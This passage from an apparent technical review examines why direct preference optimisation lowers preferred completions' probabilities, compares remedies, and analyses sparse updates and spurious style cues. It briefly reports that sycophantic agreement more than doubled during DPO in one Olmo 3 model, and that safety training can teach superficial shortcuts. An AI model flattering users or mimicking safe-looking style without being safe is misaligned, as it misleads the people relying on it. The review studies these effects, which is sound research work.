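Here $g^-_t$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability, $g^+_{\text{pair}}$ is a gradient for the preferred completion in the same pair, and $g^+_{\text{all}}$ is the average of these over the dataset. A token with a high score gets a small weight because lowering its probability would also lower that of preferred completions. Suppose a dispreferred completion has three tokens whose inner products with the preferred gradient are 1.2, 0.6 and −0.2, and the preferred gradient has norm 1. Ignoring $g^+_{\text{all}}$, the weights are 0.27, 0.38 and 0.54. The preferred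 completion's log-probability then rises by 0.56, whereas DPO would lower it by 0.6. Giving all three tokens the average weight of 0.40 would raise it by 0.37.

The normalised scores are between −1 and 1, so the weights are always between 0.27 and 0.73. GAW-PO therefore reduces the push against every token, including those that conflict with the preferred completion. To separate this general reduction from the choice of tokens, Dutulescu and colleagues also gave every token the average weight of 0.489, which is the same as DPO-Shift with $f = 0.489$. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs with $\beta = 0.002$, a value so low that ordinary DPO lost nearly all its ability on the 11 benchmarks. The average scores were:

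| Weights on dispreferred tokens | Average over 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.8 | 75.4 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.7 | 62.4 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.5 | 53.9 |

Halving the push therefore accounts for most of the recovery. Choosing the tokens adds about two points, and more than half of that gain comes from one programming benchmark. The choice makes almost no difference on the maths benchmarks. This pattern makes sense if incorrect programs contain many lines that a correct program also needs. But Dutulescu and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities of preferred completions, so their experiments don't show whether GAW-PO helps by preventing those log-probabilities from falling.

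### Keeping the pair's combined probability constant

N-DPO comes from the argument that DPO leaves the pair's combined probability undetermined. It adds a penalty to a length-normalised version of DPO:

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars denote the geometric mean of a completion's token probabilities. Im and colleagues use these means because the probabilities of whole answers are tiny and very sensitive to length. But the sum of two geometric means is not the pair's combined probability. If the preferred completion's mean is 0.6 and the dispreferred completion's is 0.5, the sum is 1.1. If the dispreferred mean then falls to 0.3, the preferred mean has to rise to 0.8 to keep the sum constant, which would raise the log-probability of a 200-token preferred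 answer by about 58. The penalty therefore discourages lowering the dispreferred mean without raising the preferred mean by the same amount.

At the strengths Im and colleagues used, the effect on a single step is small. With their settings for Llama ($\beta = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.025$), the ratio of the two weights is about 1.02 for two completions of equal length and a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 on the dispreferred side. Yet the preferred completions stayed near their original log-probabilities throughout training, so a slight imbalance seems to be enough, as with DPO-Shift.

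The explanation fits the other two models less well. Their average log-ratio fell further with N-DPO than with DPO, even though their answers improved. In Mistral, the largest fall at a single token was also greater with N-DPO, with a log-ratio of −40 compared with −23 for DPO.

Im and colleagues report in their abstract that N-DPO improved Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score by more than 20% relative to DPO, but the rise from 21.7% to 25.0% in their main results is a relative gain of 15%. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the average rose from about 65.0 to 71.2, a relative gain of just under 10%. The penalty seems to account for only part of the improvement in answers. In an ablation, adding it to length-normalised DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.9 points for Llama, 1.9 for Mistral and 0.7 for OLMo.

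### Rebalancing or redirecting the step

Reward calibration tests gradient entanglement more directly. Chen and colleagues, who derived the disentanglement band, measure the norms of the two gradients during training and set the ratio of the weights to $\|g^-\|/\|g^+\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. They multiply the preferred weight by a factor and divide the dispreferred weight by the same factor. In the example, the weights change from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.71, and the preferred completion rises by 0.28 while the dispreferred one falls by 0.57. In general, the changes at this ratio are

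$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\, d^+\|g^+\|^2(1-\rho), \qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \approx -\eta\, d^-\|g^-\|^2(1-\rho)$$

Both have the desired sign for any cosine $\rho$ below 1, but this holds only for a small step on a single pair. The actual method uses gradients from the output layer or the last trained layers and averages the ratios over recent steps.

In models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, calibration often stopped the preferred completions from falling, as the theory predicts. The effect on benchmark scores varied:

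| Model, trained with DPO | Average without calibration | Average with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 26.9 | 28.4 to 29.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The range for Pythia covers five settings of the averaging. The large gain for Mistral probably reflects the repair of a failed run rather than the typical effect of calibration. Without calibration, that model scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. Its scores on ARC and two other benchmarks match those of a collapsed model trained with a different loss to two decimal places. But it solved school maths problems about as well as the models that had not collapsed. A fault in the evaluation could produce this pattern, as could a model that always gives the same answer on those three tests. On the other three benchmarks, calibration changed its scores by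 less than one point.

Sharpness-aware training changes where the gradient is measured. It first moves the parameters a distance $\rho_s$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it at the original point. Luo and colleagues make this move only in the output layer, which adds about 2% to 3% to the training time. In their theory of the push against a dispreferred token, this changes the growth of the residual along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ from $1 + C'\lambda$ to about

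$$1 + C'\lambda\,(1 - \tilde\rho\lambda), \qquad \tilde\rho = \rho_s\|h\|/\|r\|$$

The correction is strongest where the curvature is highest, which is where they say the squeezing effect occurs. With $\tilde\rho = 0.5$, it would cut the growth by 17% at a curvature of 0.33 and by 6% at a curvature of 0.12.

The method had the predicted effects on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B. Preferred completions became more likely, dispreferred ones fell more slowly, and the model's most likely responses stopped gaining probability. But the distance that worked best for Pythia was only 0.0001. If the hidden state has a norm of 100, the move changes each token's score by at most 0.01, so each step is almost unchanged. The benefit would have to build up over many steps or come from an effect outside the theory.

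In the refusal experiment, Gemma-2B-IT refused 72.3% of the 65 test prompts before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after sharpness-aware DPO, which is three prompts more than after DPO. Adding the sharpness-aware method to CHES filtering raised the rate from 78.5% to 87.7%, or by six prompts.

A more radical approach is to search for an update that makes the preferred completion more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the output layer at random many times, record which changes have both effects, and combine the results into one update. They call this method ComPO. They first ran DPO on the pairs whose two completions differed by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model, then used ComPO on the rest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from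 32.6% with ordinary DPO to 35.8%. Dropping the remaining pairs instead gave 32.9%, and for both Mistral models tested it gave slightly lower scores than DPO on all pairs. A small difference in log-probability therefore does not reliably identify the pairs that harm DPO training.

### Changing the pairs

The explanations conflict more clearly about data than about losses. The squeezing account supports using on-policy pairs, but the accounts based on similarity imply that the completions in such pairs are often too alike.

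Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 for sampling from the model during training. They found that using on-policy samples and lowering the probability of poor answers both improved results, especially when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. Later results were more mixed. Li and Khashabi found in 2025 that on-policy pairs worked better for maths and programming, while off-policy pairs worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred completions often mattered more than whether the pairs were on-policy. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of squeezing, because on-policy and off-policy pairs usually differ in their preferred completions too.

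Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, varied only the dispreferred completions. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming problems, having already fine-tuned each model on other GPT-4o solutions. The preferred completion was always a correct solution by GPT-4o. The dispreferred completion was an incorrect program from the original model, the fine-tuned model or a smaller model. All 18 combinations with a smaller model led to better programming scores than either of the other two sources. When they gradually replaced a 14-billion-parameter model's own errors with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose from 59.7% to 63.3%.

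Errors helped most when the reference model gave them low probability. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between that probability and the final score was −0.97 across sources. To rule out other differences between the sources, Cai and colleagues took eight answers to each problem from the same model and chose either likely or unlikely ones, matched for length and for the share of unit tests passed. With answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the unlikely errors led to a score of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the likely ones.

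If squeezing were the main obstacle to good results, one would expect the opposite. The result fits the similarity account better. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one in the step that matters. A program that returns the largest number but never anything below zero is nearly right, so lowering its probability also lowers the probability of most of the correct solution.

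When Cai and colleagues used gibberish as the dispreferred completion, however, the larger models did only about as well as with further fine-tuning on the preferred completions alone. Gibberish is very unlikely text, so squeezing should be severe, but the gibberish did little harm, perhaps because the model separates it from a correct program so quickly that the weight $w$ soon becomes small. Incorrect programs written for other problems worked better than gibberish, and so did the same programs with their tokens in random order. Part of the benefit therefore comes from learning about code in general rather than from the error in a particular answer.

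Likelihood displacement may not explain the differences between sources. Cai and colleagues found that neither the changes in log-probabilities during training nor reward calibration could account for the advantage of smaller models.

Using dispreferred completions from another model also carries a risk. Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that safety training on pairs from several models can teach superficial shortcuts. A model can lower the loss by learning the writing style of the preferred completions without learning what makes an answer safe.

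Similar problems occur in reinforcement learning when a model samples several answers to a question and training lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A wrong answer may share most of its steps with a correct one, so lowering its probability can lower the correct answer's too. Deng and colleagues address this in GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, by reducing the penalty on tokens in wrong answers when the tokens' estimated gradients align with those of correct answers. Unlike in DPO, the model keeps sampling new answers, so once a wrong answer has become very unlikely, it is rarely sampled again and training rarely lowers its probability further.

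### Higher preferred log-probabilities without better answers

DPO-Shift shows most clearly that a higher preferred log-probability does not guarantee better answers, because the experiment changed a single number in the loss. As $f$ decreased, preferred completions became more likely, but scores on MT-Bench eventually fell:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
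| $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| $f = 0.7$ | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |

DPO-Shift beat DPO at three of the ten fixed values of $f$ for Llama and at none for Qwen. Yang and colleagues also report that DPO-Shift beat DPO in direct comparisons when $f$ was close to 1. But they asked the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's preferred answer, which favours a method that keeps preferred answers likely.

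By contrast, ComPO improves answers with hardly any change in log-probability. In checks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the preferred log-probability started at −46.76 and ended between −46.76 and −46.73. If those checks are typical, a change this small can't explain ComPO's gain of about three points on AlpacaEval 2.

The remedies are hard to rank across papers because even the results for ordinary DPO differ. Luo and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with DPO and got a length-controlled score of 13.1% on AlpacaEval 2, while the ComPO paper reports 9.7% for the same model and dataset. That gap is larger than the gain either study reports for its own method on this model, 0.8 points for sharpness-aware training and 2.0 for ComPO. In the refusal experiment, DPO lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on training prompts by 26 points in Razin and colleagues' runs but by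 less than 4 in Luo and colleagues', which used different training settings.

Unequal tuning also affects comparisons within a single paper. Im and colleagues list 45 combinations of settings for N-DPO and 9 for DPO, and chose among them by score on AlpacaEval 1, which is closely related to the benchmark they report. Luo and colleagues tried three distances for sharpness-aware training but kept DPO at its recommended settings. On the Reddit summaries, the model trained with the largest distance won 29.9% of comparisons against human-preferred answers, compared with 34.8% for ordinary DPO.

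GAW-PO's main comparison with DPO, at $\beta = 0.1$, has a similar weakness. GAW-PO averaged 42.0 and DPO averaged 41.0, but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high. When Dutulescu and colleagues used the higher rate for both, the two methods performed similarly at this value of $\beta$. GAW-PO had a clear advantage only at much lower values of $\beta$, where its best average also exceeded DPO's best at any value they tried.

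## Evidence from parameter updates on how selective the learning is

A change in log-probability does not show whether a model has learned a general preference or a narrow rule that happens to separate the training pairs. Learning can be too selective in several senses, and each needs its own evidence:

| Sense of selectivity | What would show that it is excessive |
|---|---|
| Few parameters change | The model does better on new prompts when more parameters are free to change |
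| Few training pairs drive the change | The model ranks new pairs badly if they resemble training pairs that had little influence |
| A learned feature responds to only some of the inputs it should cover | The model behaves as intended on some of those inputs but not on others that differ in irrelevant ways |

Learning that changes few parameters or depends on few pairs is not necessarily too selective, because a correct general rule may need few of either. Researchers can study parameters and pairs using a model's weights and its margins during training, but they need its activations to study features.

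### DPO as a linear classifier

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO is selective about both parameters and pairs. They assume that training changes the parameters so little that log-probabilities respond linearly, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the total change in the parameters. For each pair $i$, take the difference between the two completions' gradients before training:

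$$\Phi_i = \beta\,(g_i^+ - g_i^-)$$

The implicit reward margin is then $\langle\Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle$, and the DPO loss for the pair is $\log(1 + e^{-\langle\Phi_i, \Delta\theta\rangle})$. This is the loss of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with $\Phi_i$ as the input and $\Delta\theta$ as the weights. The classifier has to give every pair a positive score.

In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent produces

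$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i, \qquad A_i = \int w_i\,dt$$

where $w_i$ is the weight in the DPO gradient. This weight shrinks as a pair's margin grows, so pairs that the model separates early soon stop contributing.

If some $\Delta\theta$ gives every pair a positive score, then by a 2018 theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the scores grow without limit while the direction of $\Delta\theta$ converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the unit vector $u$ that makes the smallest score $\langle u, \Phi_i\rangle$ as large as possible. It is a combination of the vectors $\Phi_i$ of the support pairs, which are the pairs with exactly this smallest score.

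Suppose a model has two parameters and three pairs, with gradient differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2). The maximum-margin direction is (0.71, 0.71), which gives the pairs scores of 0.71, 0.71 and 2.83. The first two are support pairs, so deleting the third would leave the final direction unchanged.

The logistic loss does not guarantee that there are few support pairs. If all the gradient differences are orthogonal, every pair is a support pair, because a direction built from only some of them would give the others a score of zero. Sasaki and Sato therefore derive an upper bound on the number of support pairs, $\lambda_{\max}(K)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest score in the maximum-margin direction and $\lambda_{\max}(K)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the gradient differences. For two GPT-2 models and 100 pairs, they report bounds of 14.6 and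 11.3, and conclude that at most 14 and 11 pairs, respectively, are support pairs.

These values cannot be right. The eigenvalue is the maximum of $\sum_i \langle u, \Phi_i\rangle^2$ over unit vectors $u$. In the maximum-margin direction, each of the $n$ terms is at least $\gamma^2$, so the eigenvalue is at least $n\gamma^2$ and the bound is at least $n$. The bound is 9 / 0.5 = 18 in the example with three pairs, and it must be at least 100 for 100 pairs. It is true but never informative, so the claim that few pairs are influential depends on measurements.

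### How much weight each pair receives

Sasaki and Sato trained four models on 1,000 pairs each and added up each pair's weight $w_i$ over training. The table shows the share of the total weight that went to the top tenth of pairs. If every pair had equal weight, that share would be 10%.

| Model | After one epoch | Midway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.9% | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
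| GPT-2 Medium | 11.0% | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |

The weights become concentrated only when the model sees the same pairs repeatedly. After one epoch, which is all that many DPO recipes use, the pairs had nearly equal influence. With a much larger dataset, their influence could be less even during the first epoch, because the model may already separate many of the later pairs when it reaches them.

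The second-epoch figures are surprisingly high for accumulated totals. Each weight starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. If the weights averaged 0.5 in Llama's first epoch, the top tenth could account for at most 26% of the total after the second epoch, even if every other weight had dropped to zero. A share of 42% would require a first-epoch average below 0.2. The figures may instead describe each epoch separately, in which case the accumulated influence is less concentrated than they suggest.

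Whether concentration is harmful depends on which pairs stay difficult. The extra weight is useful if they are examples of a rare but important preference, but harmful if they have the wrong label and the rest of the data contradicts them. One experiment that would help to distinguish these cases, which Sasaki and Sato did not try, is to retrain on the top tenth of pairs and on a random tenth, then compare the two models on several kinds of new pairs.

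Likelihood displacement occurred in one run, which trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The model's average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for preferred completions and from −259 to −437 for dispreferred ones.

### Cancellation between the two completions

Sasaki and Sato also argue that each gradient difference has few large entries, because the two completions often begin with the same tokens and the gradients of these shared tokens cancel.

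In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91% to 95% of the entries in the gradient difference were near zero, compared with 4% to 20% of the entries in the supervised fine-tuning gradient, which comes from the preferred completion alone.

Shared tokens may not explain this contrast. Long answers from different models, like those in UltraFeedback, often diverge within a few words, and the cancellation is exact only up to that point. Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that the effect may disappear when the completions have nothing in common, but they do not measure how it varies with overlap.

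The comparison also depends on scale. The DPO vector includes the factor $\beta$ and the supervised one does not. Sasaki and Sato give neither the value of $\beta$ nor the threshold for "near zero". With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor alone would make every DPO entry ten times smaller. If the entries followed a bell curve and the threshold were the same for both methods, shrinking the supervised gradient tenfold would raise its near-zero share from 16% to 96% in Llama-3-8B and from 4% to 37% in GPT-2 Small. Real gradients have heavier tails, so these numbers are illustrative, but scale could account for much of the contrast in the larger models.

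The theorem that DPO updates are sparse assumes, rather than proves, that each gradient difference has few non-zero entries. The number of parameters that change is then at most that number times the number of support pairs. This limit is weak. If each pair affected a random 9% of the parameters, 50 pairs would together affect 99% of them, so the whole update is sparse only if the pairs mostly affect the same parameters.

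### Small changed subnetworks

Sasaki and Sato set out to explain an observation from *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). That paper compared the weights of released models before and after training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

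The changed weights were spread across almost all layers and weight matrices. The updates had nearly full rank, so they could not be compressed into a few directions. Two DPO runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the original. At least on these tests, freezing the other weights did no visible harm, which is evidence against excessive selectivity in the first sense.

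They also report that all of the two models' weights matched to within 0.0001. This is weak evidence, because DPO changes weights so little. If a typical weight is 0.02 and DPO changes it by a thousandth of its size, the change is 0.00002, so the model before training would also look nearly identical by that standard.

The DPO loss does not always produce sparse updates. DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged in Zephyr-7B, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as trained on unfamiliar data. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged. They concluded that familiar data is the main cause of sparsity, but the runs they compared also differed in training settings.

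### Numerical precision and the learning rate

Many weights may look unchanged only because of rounding. Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than 0.00006 is lost to rounding. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At a typical DPO learning rate of 0.0000005, a single step is more than 100 times too small to change such a weight.

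If the training program stores its only copy of the weights in bfloat16, this weight will never change. Many programs keep a 32-bit copy where small steps can accumulate, but the weight can still look unchanged when the model is saved in bfloat16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that in reinforcement learning, about 99% of the parameters had non-zero gradients at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes the sparse updates to the conversion between formats, in a 30-billion-parameter model under five reinforcement learning setups.

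The most relevant evidence for DPO comes from *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026). Shiromani trained a small Qwen model with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, using only bfloat16 weights. The share of weights that never changed was 99% at a learning rate of 0.0000005, about 90% at 0.000005, and 36% to 46% at 0.00005. The learning rate affected this share far more than the choice of loss did.

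A difference in learning rates undermines the comparison between the released models. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that the developers of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 used a learning rate ten times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for DPO. When they trained small models to imitate larger ones, 85% to 90% of weights barely changed at the lower of two learning rates, compared with 52% to 60% at the higher. Whether the training text came from the model itself made little difference, contrary to what Mukherjee and colleagues suggested.

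Changing the numerical precision of training can also test whether the updates are too sparse. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) repeated reinforcement learning runs in 32-bit precision, and the sparsity disappeared while performance stayed the same. No one seems to have published the same test for DPO, although *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which includes DPO runs, notes that updates to 32-bit weights can change every parameter.

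Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation. They compared five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and reinforcement learning methods. The visible changes fell in similar places, often in bands along the rows or columns of a weight matrix. Rounding can produce some of this overlap, because smaller changes are enough to register in small weights, and all five models started with the same small weights. Rounding would explain the bands only if small weights also cluster in rows and columns, or if training itself concentrates changes there.

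### Small updates with broad effects

Even a truly sparse update can change behaviour on many kinds of input, because every prompt passes through the same weights. Shiromani measured how far an update shifts a model's next-token probabilities on web, chat, maths and programming text, then divided this by the average shift from random weight changes of the same size. This ratio, called leverage, was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning and between 378 and 22,570 for released DPO models. DPO had moved the weights by at most about a thousandth of their total size, but in directions that the outputs are very sensitive to. Leverage measures the effect per unit of change, so supervised fine-tuning can still have a larger total effect by moving the weights much further.

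Preference optimisation can also affect behaviour that the preference data was not meant to change. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, DPO left at least two thirds of the stored weights unchanged, yet the rate of sycophantic agreement in one of these models more than doubled during DPO.

The weights to train can also be chosen at random. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1% of the parameters with reinforcement learning and matched the results of training all of them in three models. Different random subsets worked equally well, even though they shared almost no parameters.

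Shiromani's results suggest that DPO updates are similarly redundant, and that their effects do not depend on a few irreplaceable weights. Theory and measurement imply that discarding a random 90% of the DPO update in OLMo-2-1B and multiplying the rest by ten would shift the model's outputs by only about 1.6% as much as the whole update did. The same treatment ruins typical supervised updates.

### Less interference or less transfer

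A possible advantage of sparse updates is that developers can combine them through model merging, which means adding together the parameter changes from separate training runs, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Merging should work better if each run's changes don't affect the other task.

Sasaki and Sato measured this by taking the inner product of the first task's update direction with the second task's average gradient. They also measured how much the two tasks' most sensitive 1% of parameters overlap. "Helpful" and "harmless" are the two parts of Anthropic's dialogue dataset:

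| Tasks | Model | Interference, SFT | Interference, DPO | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | GPT-2 Small | 9.12 | 0.258 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Helpful and harmless | GPT-2 Medium | 3.22 | 0.191 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | GPT-2 Small | 21.2 | 1.91 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| Helpful and UltraFeedback | GPT-2 Medium | 19.8 | 0.852 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

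Interference is 11 to 35 times lower with DPO, but the second task's gradient again includes $\beta$ only for DPO. If $\beta$ was 0.1, it lowers interference tenfold by definition, leaving a reduction of 1.1 to 3.5 times. The overlap does not depend on scale, so it is better evidence that the tasks affect different parameters. Even with DPO, the overlap is far above the 0.5% expected by chance.

A low inner product is not necessarily good, either. All the values in the table are positive, which for DPO means that a small step along the first task's update would widen the average margin on the second task. That is useful transfer rather than damage. UltraFeedback also rewards helpfulness, among other qualities, so a model that learned helpfulness from Anthropic's dialogues should ideally do better on it. A low value may suggest that merging is safe, but it could equally mean that the model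 learned something specific to one dataset.

Sasaki and Sato's merging experiment gives more direct evidence. They merged GPT-2 Medium models and measured how far each task's score fell below that of a model trained on that task alone. The scores fell by 0.014 to 0.036 with DPO and by 0.030 to 0.110 with supervised fine-tuning. DPO updates therefore merged better, but the drops were smaller by a factor of two to four rather than 11 to 35. The experiment does not show whether sparsity was the reason, since smaller updates would also interfere with each other less.

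Results from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers suggest the opposite. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that these sparse updates were nearly orthogonal to one another, yet standard merging methods severely damaged the models, while models from supervised fine-tuning merged well. Sparse updates also do not necessarily protect a model's earlier abilities, although Mukherjee and colleagues had suggested they might. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, and that how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task predicted it much better. They also found that SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning on a science task.

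## Evidence from internal activations on what the features respond to

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in the space of hidden states. It is active on an input when the hidden state points strongly in that direction. A feature for dangerous requests would be too selective if it were active on requests that begin with "How do I" but not on the same requests written as stories.

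A direct test of whether preference training narrows a feature would record how strongly the feature responds to many kinds of input before and after training. If it responded to nine kinds of dangerous request before and only two after, it has become narrower. Sparse weight updates don't show narrowing, because a few weights can affect how the model processes every input. Reliance on style doesn't show it either, because a feature for bullet points may respond to lists on any subject.

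### Early studies of toxicity

In an influential early study of DPO's internal effects, Lee and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic. Training shifted the model's hidden states, and the neurons that promote toxic words became less active. Those neurons were still there, so the model had learned to bypass its ability to produce toxic text rather than losing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues found in 2025 that toxic neurons, which earlier work had emphasised, accounted for at most about a quarter of DPO's effect in the four models they examined. The rest came from small changes across many other neurons, but many neurons can still implement a narrow rule together.

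### Why pairs can teach the wrong cue

A model can separate preferred from dispreferred completions by a property that has nothing to do with quality. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse this with a simplified model in which the implicit reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. They divide the features into core ones, which determine how good an answer is, and spurious ones, which merely tend to accompany good answers. The difference in implicit reward between two completions is then

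$$\beta\big(\tilde\theta_c\cdot\Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s\cdot\Delta\phi_s\big)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features and $\tilde\theta$ the change in their weights since the reference model. DPO can learn a spurious weight because preferred completions have more of the spurious feature on average, or because differences in that feature correlate with differences in the core ones.

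Suppose the preferred completion is the more accurate one in 80% of pairs and the longer one in 80% of pairs, independently, and that each difference has size 1. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when accuracy and length both have a weight of 1.39. The model then assigns an implied probability of 80% to the longer of two equally accurate answers being preferred. Moya and colleagues stress that more pairs from the same source would not help, because they would not change the optimum.

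If the preferred completion were always the more accurate one, length would still gain weight 60% as fast as accuracy at the first step, but its share of the weight would shrink towards zero with enough training. So some reliance on a spurious cue may result from stopping training early, while the rest comes from the labels.

To reduce this reliance, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good completions that differ only in the spurious feature. Each completion counts as the winner half of the time. If $m$ is the difference in implicit reward, the loss on a tie is

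$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This is the same regulariser, apart from a constant, that Guo and colleagues found inside the DPO loss, but here it trains the model to ignore a cue. In the example, adding one tie per pair reduces the weight on length from 1.39 to 0.49, which lowers the implied probability of favouring the longer answer from 80% to 62%. The weight on accuracy falls only from 1.39 to 1.27.

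The gradient from a tie is proportional to $\tanh(m/2)$, so it is zero when the model is indifferent between the two completions and grows in size with $|m|$. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest $|m|$, which requires only forward passes. They prove that this is the best choice on average among methods that use only $m$, provided the ties have a small total weight and their spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same shape as those in the training pairs. They report that, in models from log-linear ones to language models, their selection methods reduced spurious reliance about as much as a larger random set of ties did.

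The method shows whether an irrelevant property affects the model's preferences, but someone has to suspect that property first. For example, ties that vary only in length will not reveal a preference for flattery.

### Style features under a preference loss

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, looked for the cues inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They froze two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and trained only a small adapter at one layer. The adapter reads the hidden state $h$ and computes an adjustment for every feature:

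$$v = \mathrm{sign}(Ah + b)\,\max\big(|Ah + b| - \tau,\,0\big)$$

Here $A$, $b$ and the threshold $\tau$ are the trained parameters. A positive entry of $v$ strengthens a feature, a negative one weakens it, and features below the threshold are unchanged. The adjustments then change the hidden state. Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with the SimPO loss and a penalty that favours few adjustments. The trained adapter adjusted about 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one.

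A language model sorted the features by their written descriptions. Alignment features concerned topics such as honesty, harm and refusal, while style features concerned punctuation, lists, length and the like. Ferrao and colleagues then cancelled the adapter's adjustments to each group and measured the SimPO loss:

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
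| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| No adjustments to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| No adjustments to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| No adjustments to either | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the 2B model, cancelling the style adjustments undid 58% of the improvement in the loss, and cancelling the alignment adjustments undid 1%. In the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. With both groups cancelled, the 9B adapter kept more than half of its improvement, so features outside these groups must have mattered a good deal.

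Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and about five times as much in the 9B model. To allow for classification errors, Ferrao and colleagues assumed that every wrongly included feature had no effect, which reduced the ratios to more than 21 and 3.1. The 9B figure is a little uncertain because the losses in the main results imply an adjusted ratio of about 3.6. The adjustment also ignores features that the classifier missed. In a check of 300 features from the 9B model, the classifier identified only 23 of the 67 that a human annotator had labelled as style.

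Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that could not adjust style features. The 9B adapter reached a loss of 2.62, almost as good as the original 2.46, but the 2B adapter reached only 3.90. The larger model could apparently lower the loss through several sets of features, including style. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the 9B model.

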